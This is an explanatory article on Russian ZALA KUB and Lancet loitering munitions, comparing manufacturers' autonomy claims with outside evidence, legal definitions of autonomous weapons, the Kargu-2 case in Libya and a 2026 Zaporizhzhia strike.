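# ZALA's KUB and Lancet loitering munitions in the autonomous weapons debate

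## What are the KUB and the Lancet, and what does ZALA say they can do?

The KUB and the Lancet are Russian loitering munitions, small uncrewed aircraft that can circle over an area, dive into a target and explode. Both are made by ZALA, a drone manufacturer that joined the Kalashnikov Concern in January 2015. Kalashnikov, best known for the AK-47 rifle, is part of the Russian state corporation Rostec. Since 2019 these companies have advertised the two weapons sometimes as aircraft that fly to a point a person has set, and sometimes as aircraft that find targets on their own. The advertisements have made the KUB and the Lancet a recurring example in the international dispute over autonomous weapons, which select their own targets.

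ZALA showed the KUB (also written KUB-BLA or KYB) in February 2019 at IDEX, an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. Rostec's launch announcement, *Kalashnikov Concern created KYB-UAV*, lists a payload of 3 kg, a flight time of 30 minutes and a speed of 80 to 130 km/h. According to the trade site Army Technology, Ukraine said it had shot one down over Kyiv in March 2022, in the first weeks of the full-scale invasion.

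The Lancet followed in June 2019. It weighs up to 12 kg at take-off, and one version, the Lancet-3, flies for 40 minutes. Russian forces used it in Syria and then, on a far larger scale, in Ukraine. Lancets usually work with reconnaissance drones that find the targets, according to DroneXL's *The Promising Yet Flawed Journey of the Lancet Drone* (2024). ZALA now sells the munitions together with its own reconnaissance drone, the Z-16. The company claimed 3,000 targets hit between July 2022 and February 2025, according to Novichkov's report from its stand, *IDEX 2025* (2025), and more than 4,000 destroyed by that November, according to Novichkov's *Dubai Airshow 2025* (2025). Neither figure shows who picked the targets.

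### How to tell whether a weapon is autonomous

Analysts have applied the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon to ZALA's products. The January 2023 wording of the department's Directive 3000.09, as given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means deciding which object to attack, and engaging means attacking it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only what a person has already selected, even if it steers itself to the target. The directive does not outlaw autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and think tanks keep citing a US requirement for a human in the loop, a person who approves each strike,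 when no such requirement exists. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update to the wording because no one can agree on what the term means.

Article 36, a British organisation that presses for legal limits on weapons, takes a different approach. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019) describes a process in which sensors produce data, a computer analyses the data, and force follows if the data meet certain conditions, all within a span of time and space where no person intervenes. The conditions form a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to strike. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) applies the term "autonomous weapon" to any system whose sensors determine where and when force occurs by matching the surroundings against such a profile.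 This broad definition includes anti-missile defences such as Iron Dome, which Article 36 would regulate but not prohibit, and it does not depend on artificial intelligence.

The two tests can classify the Lancet differently. The US wording depends on what a weapon can do, so a Lancet with a working autonomous mode would qualify even if its crews always steered it by hand. Article 36 looks at the process in use. In its example, an armed drone that strikes a specific target under an operator's control is not part of an autonomous weapon system, but the same drone becomes part of one when a separate computer and sensor direct it. By that reasoning, a munition with no recognition software of its own would count if software on a reconnaissance drone sent it to a target and nobody intervened.

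States discuss these matters under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). A Group of Governmental Experts has met on autonomous weapons since 2017. The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice any one state can block a decision. In 2021 the group met for 20 days and adopted no substantive report, according to *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* by UNODA, the UN disarmament office. The group's later mandate, which UNODA reproduces, was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". By the group's final session in September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The treaty's review conference in November agreed only to "elaborate,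 by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

### The makers' claims from 2019 to 2026

In February 2019, Kalashnikov described the KUB's targeting in one sentence. Defence Blog's *Kalashnikov promotes its ‘suicide drone’ in the MENA region* carried the English text, which says target coordinates are "specified manually or acquired from payload targeting image". In Rostec's own, more awkward translation, the aircraft flies to coordinates set by hand "or to the image from the guidance target load". Rostec called the KUB an "intellectual" weapon but did not mention artificial intelligence or target recognition.

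Four months later, Kalashnikov's launch text for the Lancet went much further, advertising it as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target", as printed in Russian Aviation's *Kalashnikov presented precision UAV weapon system ZALA LANCET* (2019). Neither company has published a stronger claim about either weapon, and other statements from the same summer narrow it. Air Recognition's *Kalashnikov completes kamikaze ZALA drone trials*, based on remarks by ZALA's Alexander Zakharov to the state news agency TASS, says the Lancet independently detects "the assigned target", which implies that somebody assigned it. Army Recognition reported that Kalashnikov's director general, Vladimir Dmitriyev, described a television unit that lets an operator control the munition even in the last stage of flight. ZALA AERO's *ZALA Lancet drone* says both that the Lancet is capable of "independent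 reconnaissance and attacking a target" and that it keeps video contact with its operator until impact. These statements are consistent with a weapon that has manual and autonomous modes, but equally consistent with a manually guided weapon whose advertising exaggerates its autonomy.

On 27 August 2019 the company announced a separate product, AIVI (Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification). According to ZALA AERO's *New technology based on artificial intelligence AIVI* (2019), it recognises objects "by class and type" in real time on board a drone. ZALA AERO lists its uses as aerial reconnaissance, rescue at sea and on land, the search for missing people, and environmental monitoring for fires, oil spills and illegal dumps. The company names no weapon there or in a longer promotional article, *Keeping up with the times*. Army Technology lists AIVI among the KUB's features but gives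 no evidence for the link.

Zakharov later played down the technology, saying in a July 2023 television interview that the Lancet runs on specific algorithms and decision processes, not artificial intelligence, according to Israel Noticias, a secondhand source in Spanish. By 2025 ZALA was advertising AI again. Novichkov reported that at IDEX in February 2025, AI elements in the munitions themselves provided "automatic search and identification of priority targets". At Dubai in November, the advertised upgrade was instead vision software on the Z-16E reconnaissance drone that detects, identifies and tracks targets automatically. In April 2026, www1.ru (2026) relayed ZALA's similar account of a Z-16 that marks targets without the operator's constant participation and sends the result to the ground station.

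Recognition software on a reconnaissance drone gives people at a ground station information to act on, but in a munition already over its target, the next step after recognition is the strike.

ZALA gave its most detailed statement about that last step in June 2026, at the Fleet-2026 naval show. It said the Lancet carries a hardware and software system called IRRA, which marks possible targets. Once the operator confirms one, the munition locks on and follows it by itself. If the link then breaks, for instance under jamming, the munition can still complete the attack. Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта способность «Ланцета» довести атаку до конца даже без участия человека* (2026), a Russian news report, gives this sequence, although its headline describes an attack "without human participation". Balakirev's *Zala*, a report on the same statement for the state outlet Vesti, omits the operator's confirmation,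 so a reader would take the Lancet for a weapon that chooses and attacks targets by itself.

When the confirmation is included, the claim describes terminal guidance, which is software that steers a weapon onto a target a person has already chosen. US policy has long addressed lost communications. An older version of the Department of Defense's directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, after losing communications, not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A Lancet would comply with that rule if it continued towards a confirmed vehicle, but not if it lost the vehicle and switched to another. ZALA has not said what the Lancet does when it loses the vehicle.

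The August 2026 reports on IRRA are based on weaker evidence. Lenta.ru's *Интеллектуальное наведение «Ланцета» оценили* (2026) relays a post by the Telegram channel Voennaya Khronika about footage of a strike by Russia's 42nd Motor Rifle Division. The channel's author supposed, from the detection range and "a number of indirect signs", that the drone collects several parameters of an object before classing it as suitable to attack. This is an outsider's inference from video, and it does not establish whether a person confirmed the target.

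On 11 November 2026 ZALA presented "Arsenal", an onboard computing platform compatible with all its drones. According to Lenta.ru's *Дроны ZALA ударят по цели без спутниковой навигации* (2026), ZALA claims that Arsenal can autonomously search for, classify and track objects in camera and thermal images, calculate their speed and distance, and navigate without satellites. Searching and classifying are most of what "select" means in the US definition. The list does not include the decision to attack, and ZALA did not say whether an operator still makes it. Compatibility with every ZALA drone also does not mean that the company has fitted Arsenal to any Lancet or KUB at the front.

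### Gregory Allen's test of the KUB claim

In March 2022, press reports suggested that the KUB might be using artificial intelligence to choose targets in Ukraine. Two months later, Gregory Allen examined the basis for these reports in *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute where he then directed the AI governance project. He found that their only basis was two company texts, the AIVI press release and the 2019 KUB announcement.

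Allen pointed out that the press release never mentions the KUB or any military application, and describes a product line for industry and agriculture. ZALA's English pages support him on the KUB. They support him less clearly on military applications, because the first use they list is "aerial reconnaissance", which could well be military, though it is not attack. Allen also gave a technical reason for doubt. Recognition software of this kind is trained on large numbers of labelled images that closely resemble what it will be used to recognize, and a company can collect those from farms and pipelines far more easily than from an enemy's army.

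Allen argued that coordinates "acquired from payload targeting image" could come from an ordinary arrangement in which an operator picks the target while watching the drone's video. A Rostec executive had called the KUB a domestic analogue of the Israeli Orbiter 1K, whose operators select targets this way. The drone then holds its lock and flies to the target. Weapons of this type are "fire and forget", like the Javelin and Stinger missiles. They fall outside the US definition of an autonomous weapon because a person has selected the target.

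ZALA's 2019 article on the Lancet complicates the comparison, because in it the company wrote that the Lancet has a television guidance channel, "unlike" the KUB. If the KUB sent no live picture, its operator could not have chosen a target from one, and the image in the announcement must have come from somewhere else, perhaps another aircraft. The simplest reading is then that the KUB flies to coordinates. TASS reported in February 2025 that Kalashnikov described a successor, the KUB-10E, in the same way, as following preset coordinates and satellite navigation.

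Allen also argued that it would have been odd for Kalashnikov to build AI targeting into the KUB and not advertise it, because the company was promoting the drone hard to foreign buyers and had talked openly about wanting a "fully automated combat module". He acknowledged that this inference cannot rule out a quiet upgrade. Later marketing supports it, though. According to the defence publisher Janes, Kalashnikov does claim a homing seeker with AI support for another successor, the Kub-10ME, which suggests that the group advertises such features when it has them to sell.

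Allen judged the Lancet differently because its maker, Kalashnikov, had itself claimed that the weapon could find targets autonomously. The same Rostec executive also likened it to the Israeli Harpy-2, or Harop. The original Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, can loiter for hours in search of radar emissions to attack, so this sort of autonomy does not need modern AI. Allen concluded that Kalashnikov was marketing the Lancet as a capable autonomous weapon that a user could also control remotely, but he did not conclude that it worked as marketed. Russia had flown it in Syria under remote control, and he expected jamming in Ukraine to tempt commanders to use the autonomous mode "if the system's performance matches Kalashnikov's advertising".

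### What outsiders have found in the Lancet

The Kyiv Independent reported that a Lancet displayed by Ukrainian authorities in March 2023 contained chips from the American firms Nvidia and Xilinx. *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, identifies an Nvidia Jetson module, a small computer suited to image processing. The institute writes that the module enables the drone to seek and track specific objects autonomously. The module's presence is a finding, but the claim about what it enables is partly an inference. The hardware limits what the software could do, but the module's presence doesn't establish what the software did on a given flight.

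By early 2024, video from the Lancet showed its targeting display naming vehicles, where it had previously shown a generic "target lock" label, according to SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024). That points to target recognition software, which labels objects by class. Such software could equally help an operator choose a target or replace the operator. Russian channels presented some Lancet footage as autonomous target identification, but analysts at the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express attributed the effect to advanced image processing and target tracking, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone*.

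It is less clear how well the automation works. In February 2024, DroneXL described significant problems in achieving autonomy and doubts about the automated mode. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, wrote that Russia and Ukraine were racing to develop and deploy AI drones, and that success could reduce reliance on human operators. Both accounts predate the IRRA system of 2026, which may be much better.

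After Lancet debris turned up in central Kyiv in March 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the GUR, gave the most direct outside statement on how the Lancet is now guided. UNN's *The GUR confirmed Lancet debris during a Russian attack* reports the directorate as saying that an operator guides the Lancet in real time, and that Russia is trying to add elements of autonomous guidance, including modules based on Nvidia's Jetson. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so the GUR has reason to stress the danger of Russian weapons, which makes its description of a human-guided Lancet more credible.

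It has described another Russian drone, the V2U, quite differently, and so have analysts elsewhere. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous system in combat, and identifies that system as the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who took apart intercepted V2Us found enough computing power to run recognition and decision software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the aircraft. Observers had also seen V2Us select targets independently. The Lancet has comparable computing power, but the Institute for Science and International Security also found communication components in it, and the GUR reports an operator using the link.

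## How have campaigners and scholars argued from these weapons?

In March 2022, photographs of wrecked KUBs in Kyiv appeared on Telegram and Twitter, and journalists began to write about killer robots. Wired's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (2022) said the KUB could identify targets with artificial intelligence. The evidence was ZALA's advertising for its AIVI recognition software, but Allen later pointed out that this advertising never mentions the KUB.

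The experts Wired interviewed disagreed about what the photographs meant. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher affiliated with a US consortium for the study of terrorism, said of killer robots, "that technology is here, and it's being used". Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, expected them to spread unless more Western countries supported a ban. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania was sceptical, saying that companies "talk up their autonomous features" when the autonomy often consists of flight corrections that help the drone hit a target an operator has identified. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on the Russian military at the think tank CNA, doubted that Russia would release a highly autonomous drone into such a chaotic war. He asked how a drone could make sense of the battlefield if Russia's ground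 forces could not.

These positions conflict less than they seem. Tegmark was forecasting proliferation, while Horowitz and Bendett were discussing what drones like the KUB could do at the time. Only Kallenborn's remark depends on a weapon that already worked this way, and he also warned that full autonomy is hard to detect.

Neowin's *AI in warfare*, which relays a story from the Daily Star, presents a fourth commentator, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, as speaking about the KUB when he says that letting machines decide who lives and dies "would take technology too far". The quotation comes from *Ban Killer Robots* (2012), a Human Rights Watch press release issued more than six years before Kalashnikov showed the KUB. It states the organisation's general position and is not evidence that Human Rights Watch had examined this weapon.

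Campaigners who spoke to reporters that month were more careful. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots*, begins with an unexploded KUB on a Kyiv street and quotes Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, which takes part in the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Coyle accepted that a human operator still made the targeting decision with loitering munitions. She worried that a manufacturer could easily remove the operator, and that no regulation sets the limit. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and spokesman for the campaign, feared that automation would speed up fighting until people could not respond without AI, and that each new use of AI would create demand for the next.

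Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK, a British group that researches armed drones, made the fullest argument of this kind. He had written of a "drift" in Drone Wars UK's *Loitering munitions, the Ukraine war, and the drift towards 'killer robots'* (2022). In *It's time to stop the drift towards 'Killer Robots'* (2023), he found no evidence that the KUBs used in Ukraine had operated autonomously, and called the manufacturer's claims "almost certainly exaggerated". He still saw a danger, because a technical upgrade could remove the need for a person's approval. His argument would hold even if every KUB flew to coordinates that a soldier had typed in. But it needs evidence that each generation of weapons leaves less to the operator, and there is little from the KUB because outsiders know so little about its targeting. The Lancet's later recognition software fits the argument better.

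### What Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch have published

Human Rights Watch is a founding member of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a new treaty. Both organisations seem to name the KUB and the Lancet only rarely, and their case does not depend on either weapon. It would be the same if the KUB turned out to be an ordinary guided weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) objects to all weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". The organisation's *Killer Robots* page defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets through sensor processing rather than human input. It acknowledges that some have existed for years, within limits on their type, area and duration of use.

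Stop Killer Robots follows individual weapons through a research team, Automated Decision Research. The team tracks both existing systems and those that companies have announced, according to the campaign's *Research and monitoring*. Kayser's (2022) paper for the team, *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, presents ten examples, including the Turkish Kargu.

In the autumn of 2022 the team responded to Russian attacks on Kyiv with the Iranian-designed Shahed-136. Connolly, in *Loitering munitions with autonomous capabilities used in Ukraine*, treats the Shahed as part of a trend towards autonomy and mentions neither of ZALA's munitions. The Shahed is a poor example of a machine choosing targets because it flies to satellite coordinates that someone has loaded. For the same reason, Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, decline to class it as a loitering munition.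 The civilian casualties that Connolly describes are better evidence of where Russia aims its drones than of whether people or machines select the targets.

### Bode and Watts's catalogue of 24 weapons

The most detailed scholarly use of the KUB and the Lancet is in that 2023 study. Ingvild Bode, of the University of Southern Denmark, and Tom Watts, of Royal Holloway, University of London, wrote it in collaboration with Article 36, and like Article 36 they want binding rules. They catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. Each entry covers the weapon's range, sensors and warhead, as well as how much of the flying it does itself, what it can do by itself in an attack, and what its operator does.

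Bode and Watts used only open sources. They preferred documents from manufacturers and defence ministries, and added trade journalism, other catalogues and social media posts. Russian speakers helped with the ZALA material. They acknowledge that information on some weapons is missing and that manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to win orders. They also cannot see the rules under which soldiers operate the weapons, so they "cannot claim to know whether these capabilities are used in practice". These limits matter a good deal for the Lancet, because its entry relies on ZALA's advertising, which may overstate the weapon's autonomy.

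All 24 weapons that Bode and Watts studied appeared to have some automated navigation, and manufacturers advertised most of them as having a human in the loop. Fourteen could carry warheads for use against people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence only for the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2.

The study separately lists eight weapons that companies or commentators had described as having target recognition software. The list includes the KUB but not the Lancet-3. Elsewhere, the study finds it unclear whether the KUB uses AI in targeting, for the same reason Allen gave. Both findings can be true, since recognition software can be simpler than AI, but the KUB's place on the list is weak evidence of what it can do.

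The chapter on Ukraine, which runs to January 2023, gives more detail about how the KUB was used. Ukrainian officials reported that one came down on a tall building in Podil, a historic district of Kyiv, and set the roof on fire. It carried metal balls meant to wound people. Russia's defence ministry later released video of a KUB striking an M777 howitzer.

Bode and Watts interpret ZALA's sentence about coordinates "set manually or based on an image" as describing two modes. The operator either enters coordinates or loads pictures of a type of target before launch, in which case the KUB searches for a match. It is unclear whether anyone checks the match before the strike. Kahn also reported, citing ZALA, that operators can upload a target image before launch. The KUB is an autonomous weapon if it searches for a match and nobody checks it, but a guided one if the image is live video, as Allen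 thought. ZALA's sentence is too short to show which reading is right. Bode and Watts also quote a report that the KUB works only against static targets, which fits a weapon that flies to coordinates better than one that searches for targets.

The Lancet-3 appeared in large numbers only from October 2022, mostly in eastern and southern Ukraine. Its software seemed designed mainly for stationary objects. Most known targets were vehicles, radars and air defences, but the Russian state agency RIA Novosti also reported strikes on troops in open fortifications, woods and houses, some with thermobaric warheads, which produce a larger blast than ordinary explosive. According to Bode and Watts, the Lancet lets operators inspect a target before the strike. They also cite a report that it can fly to a holding area and find a target with its camera "without human guidance".

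They conclude from this that both armies appeared to keep a human in the loop, but that many of their munitions seemed to have a "latent" ability to strike without one. The evidence for this ability is weak. Much of it is advertising, and officials' remarks are not much more reliable. Bode and Watts quote the Ukrainian officer Yaroslav Honchar, who said in October 2022 that Ukraine already conducted "fully robotic operations" but said in a later interview, "We have not crossed this line yet".

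### Can a person approve a strike without controlling it?

Bode and Watts's main argument, which does not depend on latent ability, is that a person's approval can become nominal, so that it is still given but no longer restrains anything. Software finds and labels an object, and the operator sees the label along with the picture. The operator may be under fire, short of time and little trained in how the software fails, and people tend to trust a machine's output more than they should (automation bias). When the operator presses the button, the record shows a human decision even if the approval was nominal.

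Campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful human control" rather than just a human in the loop. Burt says this means the person must understand how the weapon works, be aware of what its use will do in the particular situation, and know that they will be held accountable for the result. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey add a legal reason in a 2026 Asia Times article. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Schwarz and Dorsey argue that this judgement is qualitative, so a technically accurate strike may still be unlawful. Kahn gives the example of a system that correctly identifies an enemy tank but does not recognise that it is parked next to a kindergarten.

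The best evidence that human control can be nominal comes from air defence. Burt lists failures that include the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and two attacks by Patriot batteries on friendly aircraft in 2003. He blames the speed of the systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands on operators, who had turned from active controllers into passive supervisors. But an air defence crew may have seconds to react to a possible threat to their lives, whereas a crew attacking a parked howitzer with a Lancet can have much longer. Bode and Watts answer that soldiers who launch munitions from the front line work under great stress. This applies most to weapons that fit in a backpack, and less to the Lancet, which is launched from a catapult and has a range of about 40 km. Nobody has published a study of how Lancet operators respond to their software's suggestions.

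Horowitz's remark about flight corrections points to the main objection, that terminal guidance leaves the choice of target with the operator. What is known of the Lancet in action mostly supports him. The Kyiv Independent reported that crews launch it only after a reconnaissance drone has found the target. In footage described by Defence Blog, the operator holds an object inside a large square on the screen until the display shows "target acquired" and the crosshair stays fixed on it. The use of reconnaissance drones also weakens another of Bode and Watts's claims, that a loitering munition's specific target is unclear at launch, so force could fall anywhere within its range. When a Lancet is sent after a howitzer that another drone is watching, its target is known at launch.

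Bode and Watts concede part of the objection, writing that weapons whose operators authorise each strike "cannot neatly be classified" as autonomous. They reply that classification overlooks whether the operator can still change the decision after choosing a target. Most of the munitions in the catalogue reportedly let the operator call off an attack if, for example, a civilian walks into view, but an operator who has lost the link cannot do so. They also argue that armies are setting a precedent, without debate, for how little control is acceptable. In a shorter article for the Red Cross's law blog, they warn states against treating current practice as best practice.

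Their recommendations to states follow from these concerns:

- keep real-time, direct human assessment of each targeting decision;
- limit how long and over what area such weapons may operate, and develop ways for them to deactivate or destroy themselves if they lose contact with the operator;
- prohibit machine learning and other unpredictable AI in their targeting;
- keep munitions that function as autonomous weapons out of populated areas;
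- prohibit autonomous targeting of people, and allow it only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks;
- publish more about operators' control and training.

The ban on machine learning would be the broadest. It could prohibit recognition software even where an operator approves every strike, and so cover weapons that are not autonomous under either the US definition or Article 36's.

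### One strike in four versions

In this hypothetical attack, a reconnaissance drone finds a howitzer at the edge of a village, and a crew launches a loitering munition. The table applies the US definition of an autonomous weapon and Article 36's.

| What happens | Autonomous under the US definition? | Autonomous under Article 36's definition? | Where the person's judgement could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
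| The operator steers the munition to impact | No | No | The operator misreads a poor picture, or attacks civilians on purpose |
| The operator chooses the howitzer, the link drops, and software finishes the attack | No, if the software keeps to that howitzer | No, on the same condition | Villagers approach after the link drops, and the operator cannot call off the strike |
| Software proposes the howitzer and the operator approves | No, if the munition cannot strike without approval | No, if the operator really assesses the picture | The operator trusts a wrong label, or overlooks what is next to the target |
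| Software searches an area for howitzers and strikes one | Yes | Yes | The crew must judge the risk before launch, without knowing which object the munition will hit or who will be near it |

The US and Article 36 definitions give different results if approval is a setting the crew can switch off. The munition then meets the US definition even with the setting on, but a strike in which a person assessed the picture does not meet Article 36's definition.

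Human Rights Watch's test of "meaningful human control" is stricter. A strike might fail it if the operator had only two seconds and a blurred image, even if the munition could never fire without approval. Judging a real strike would require knowing how much time the operator had, how they were trained and what they could see, and manufacturers seldom publish those details.

The Lancet's IRRA system, as ZALA described it in June 2026, combines two of these versions: software proposes a target for the operator to approve, and software finishes the attack if the link drops. If that account is accurate and the Lancet keeps to the confirmed vehicle, the strike is not autonomous under either definition. It still carries the risks of both versions, because an operator might confirm a wrong suggestion and then lose the means to correct it. The self-deactivation that Bode and Watts recommend would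 prevent the Lancet from finishing an attack without a link, which is the feature ZALA advertises. An army that expects jamming has a reason to refuse self-deactivation, since an enemy could then stop the weapon by cutting its link.

A strike in July 2026 shows that real cases can fall between the versions. Schwarz and Dorsey, citing New York Times reporting, write in Asia Times that Russia programmed a drone to fly to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and that on the approach an AI system picked the exact point to hit, probably the propane tanks. A person selected the target if it was the petrol station, but software did if it was the tanks. Three civilians died. Schwarz and Dorsey do not name the drone's maker. Seven weeks after the strike, Euronews' *UN and Red Cross warn risks have intensified* (2026) still reported no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons.

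On either description, someone had already decided to send an armed drone to a petrol station. Gerald Mako makes a related point about Russian drones, including the Lancet, in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). He writes that people still make the final decision to attack, yet Russian forces have struck homes, hospitals and civilian vehicles. He cites 577 civilians killed by short-range drones in 2025, a figure that is not specific to the Lancet. Some of those drones trail a fibre-optic cable that jamming cannot affect, so their operators keep full control until impact, and Mako reports that Russian crews have used them to hunt civilians. Human control does not remove the danger he describes, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would offer little protection against it.

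## What does the Kargu-2 case in Libya show about proving autonomy?

According to Bode and Watts, news coverage has widely presented Libya as the place where an autonomous weapon was first used in combat. The weapon was the Kargu-2, a 7 kg quadcopter loitering munition from the Turkish company STM, with a range of 10 km and a flight time of half an hour. In 2020 Turkey was supplying the Government of National Accord, which held Tripoli, in its war against the commander Khalifa Haftar's forces. The story of an autonomous attack comes from two sentences in a 548-page UN document.

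### What the UN panel wrote

Paragraph 63 of the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (S/2021/229, 2021) describes an offensive by the Tripoli government's forces. The UN panel, which monitored sanctions including an arms embargo, wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating Haftar troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this "fire, forget and find".

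The word "find" suggests a weapon that searches for its own target. But a weapon that does not require a link may still have one, and the panel did not state which mode operators used. The word "or" also leaves open which convoys the Kargu-2 attacked, if any. The panel also did not state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Bode and Watts point to "significant casualties" in the next paragraph, but the panel used that phrase for losses of Pantsir air defence systems.

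The date usually given for the attacks, March 2020, is uncertain. The Tripoli government's prime minister announced the offensive on 27 March, and the panel wrote only that the attacks came "subsequently". Its table of embargo violations lists 27 May as the date the panel identified the Kargu-2 transfer, which may have happened earlier.

The panel gave little evidence for the passage. One footnote covers the whole discussion of how foreign weapons changed the war. It lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media, but does not link any of them to the Kargu-2. Annex 30, which paragraph 63 cites, is a one-page infographic about the weapon. The panel had more evidence for the cargo ship *Bana*, including testimony from three crew members, photographs of howitzers on board and a fuel receipt from Tripoli's port. The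 difference makes sense because the panel's job was to establish that Turkey had sent weapons to Libya, and a Kargu-2 breached the embargo whether or not a person steered it.

Some readers took the passage as settled fact. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) opens with a drone that "autonomously attacked soldiers" in Libya. The article then quotes Kallenborn, a policy fellow at the university, who was more careful: "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". He was sure only that the weapon could attack that way, and he expected verification to be difficult. Bode and Watts cite his later article, "If a Killer Robot Were Used, Would We Know?", when they conclude that it is still unclear which mode was used in Libya.

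### STM's changing descriptions

Kallenborn's confidence about the capability matched STM's advertising at the time. In a 2018 video, which Bode and Watts describe, STM called the Kargu an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" with real-time target detection, and appeared to show it identifying and striking a stationary pickup truck. STM advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", but it also said the drone could "fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates", and a weapon that flies to coordinates a person has entered is not choosing a target.

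After the UN report attracted worldwide attention, STM changed how it described the drone. In June 2021 its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. In a press release the next month, STM said the drone was autonomous only in navigation. In newer brochures, it dropped "autonomous" from the product's description and stated that the operator fully performs the strike. An STM spokesperson called the information in the UN report "speculative, unverified". But the company kept advertising automatic target recognition, and Güleryüz said the software could tell humans, animals and vehicles apart.

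Bode and Watts judge that STM most likely changed how it described the Kargu-2 rather than the machine itself, and that the UN report probably prompted the change. The timing supports this, as does the fact that the brochures still mentioned target recognition. If the machine didn't change, the Kargu-2 may always have been able to attack by itself, which would make the denials false, or STM may have exaggerated its autonomy until the claims became embarrassing. Bode and Watts lean towards the first explanation, because they treat the older advertising as support for the panel's account. But they also suggest that STM may have prioritised the marketing value of autonomy and AI before the UN report.

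### How ZALA's case compares

| | Kargu-2 | KUB and Lancet |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | STM's advertising, then a UN panel | ZALA's and Kalashnikov's advertising, then analysts' readings of footage and wreckage |
| Evidence of use | The UN panel reported the weapon in Libya but did not state its mode | Wrecks and videos of many strikes; Ukrainian military intelligence says an operator guides the Lancet in real time |
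| Maker's incentive | To sell an advanced drone; after the UN report, to protect its reputation | To win buyers at arms fairs and supply an army that faces jamming |
| Direction of travel | STM withdrew the word "autonomous" in 2021 | ZALA advertised more autonomy in 2026 |

The UN panel had no commercial interest in drones, so its statement is more credible than ZALA's advertising. However, there is far more physical evidence from the Lancet than from the Kargu-2, and most of it shows a person choosing the target.

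STM and ZALA have changed how they describe their weapons in opposite directions, but neither trend is a good measure of what the weapons can do, because STM was answering an accusation and ZALA was promoting new products. A company's statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the company's interest. In June 2026, ZALA said that an operator confirms the Lancet's target, and a firm that boasts of autonomy has little commercial reason to invent that step. STM's similar assurance is weaker evidence because STM was defending itself.

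### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

The Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left better evidence about how a weapon chose its target. The drone was a Molniya, which is small and looks like a model aeroplane. Neither the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) nor Meduza's summary of it, *NYT* (2026), names the manufacturer or connects the drone to ZALA.

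Ukrainian investigators found that the drones recovered in the city, including this one, had cameras but no antennas, and that the group of about six that flew on 6 July transmitted no radio signals. These findings rule out an operator steering by radio, but the drones could still have flown to stored coordinates, as the Shahed does, rather than picking their own targets. An operator could also have controlled them through a fibre-optic cable, although a cable spool should be easy to spot in an intact wreck.

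Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside the drones. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But it is weak evidence that a particular strike was autonomous, because another Jetson module was found in the Lancet, which operators guide. Ukrainian intelligence also reported a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, according to The Insider.

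The software is the strongest evidence. The module was unencrypted, so investigators could see stored images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. They could also read code that they said showed which kinds of object, including propane tanks, the developers had trained the drone to recognise and attack. Since the drone had no radio link and its code contained a list of targets, people most likely chose the petrol station and meant the software to choose the exact point of attack.

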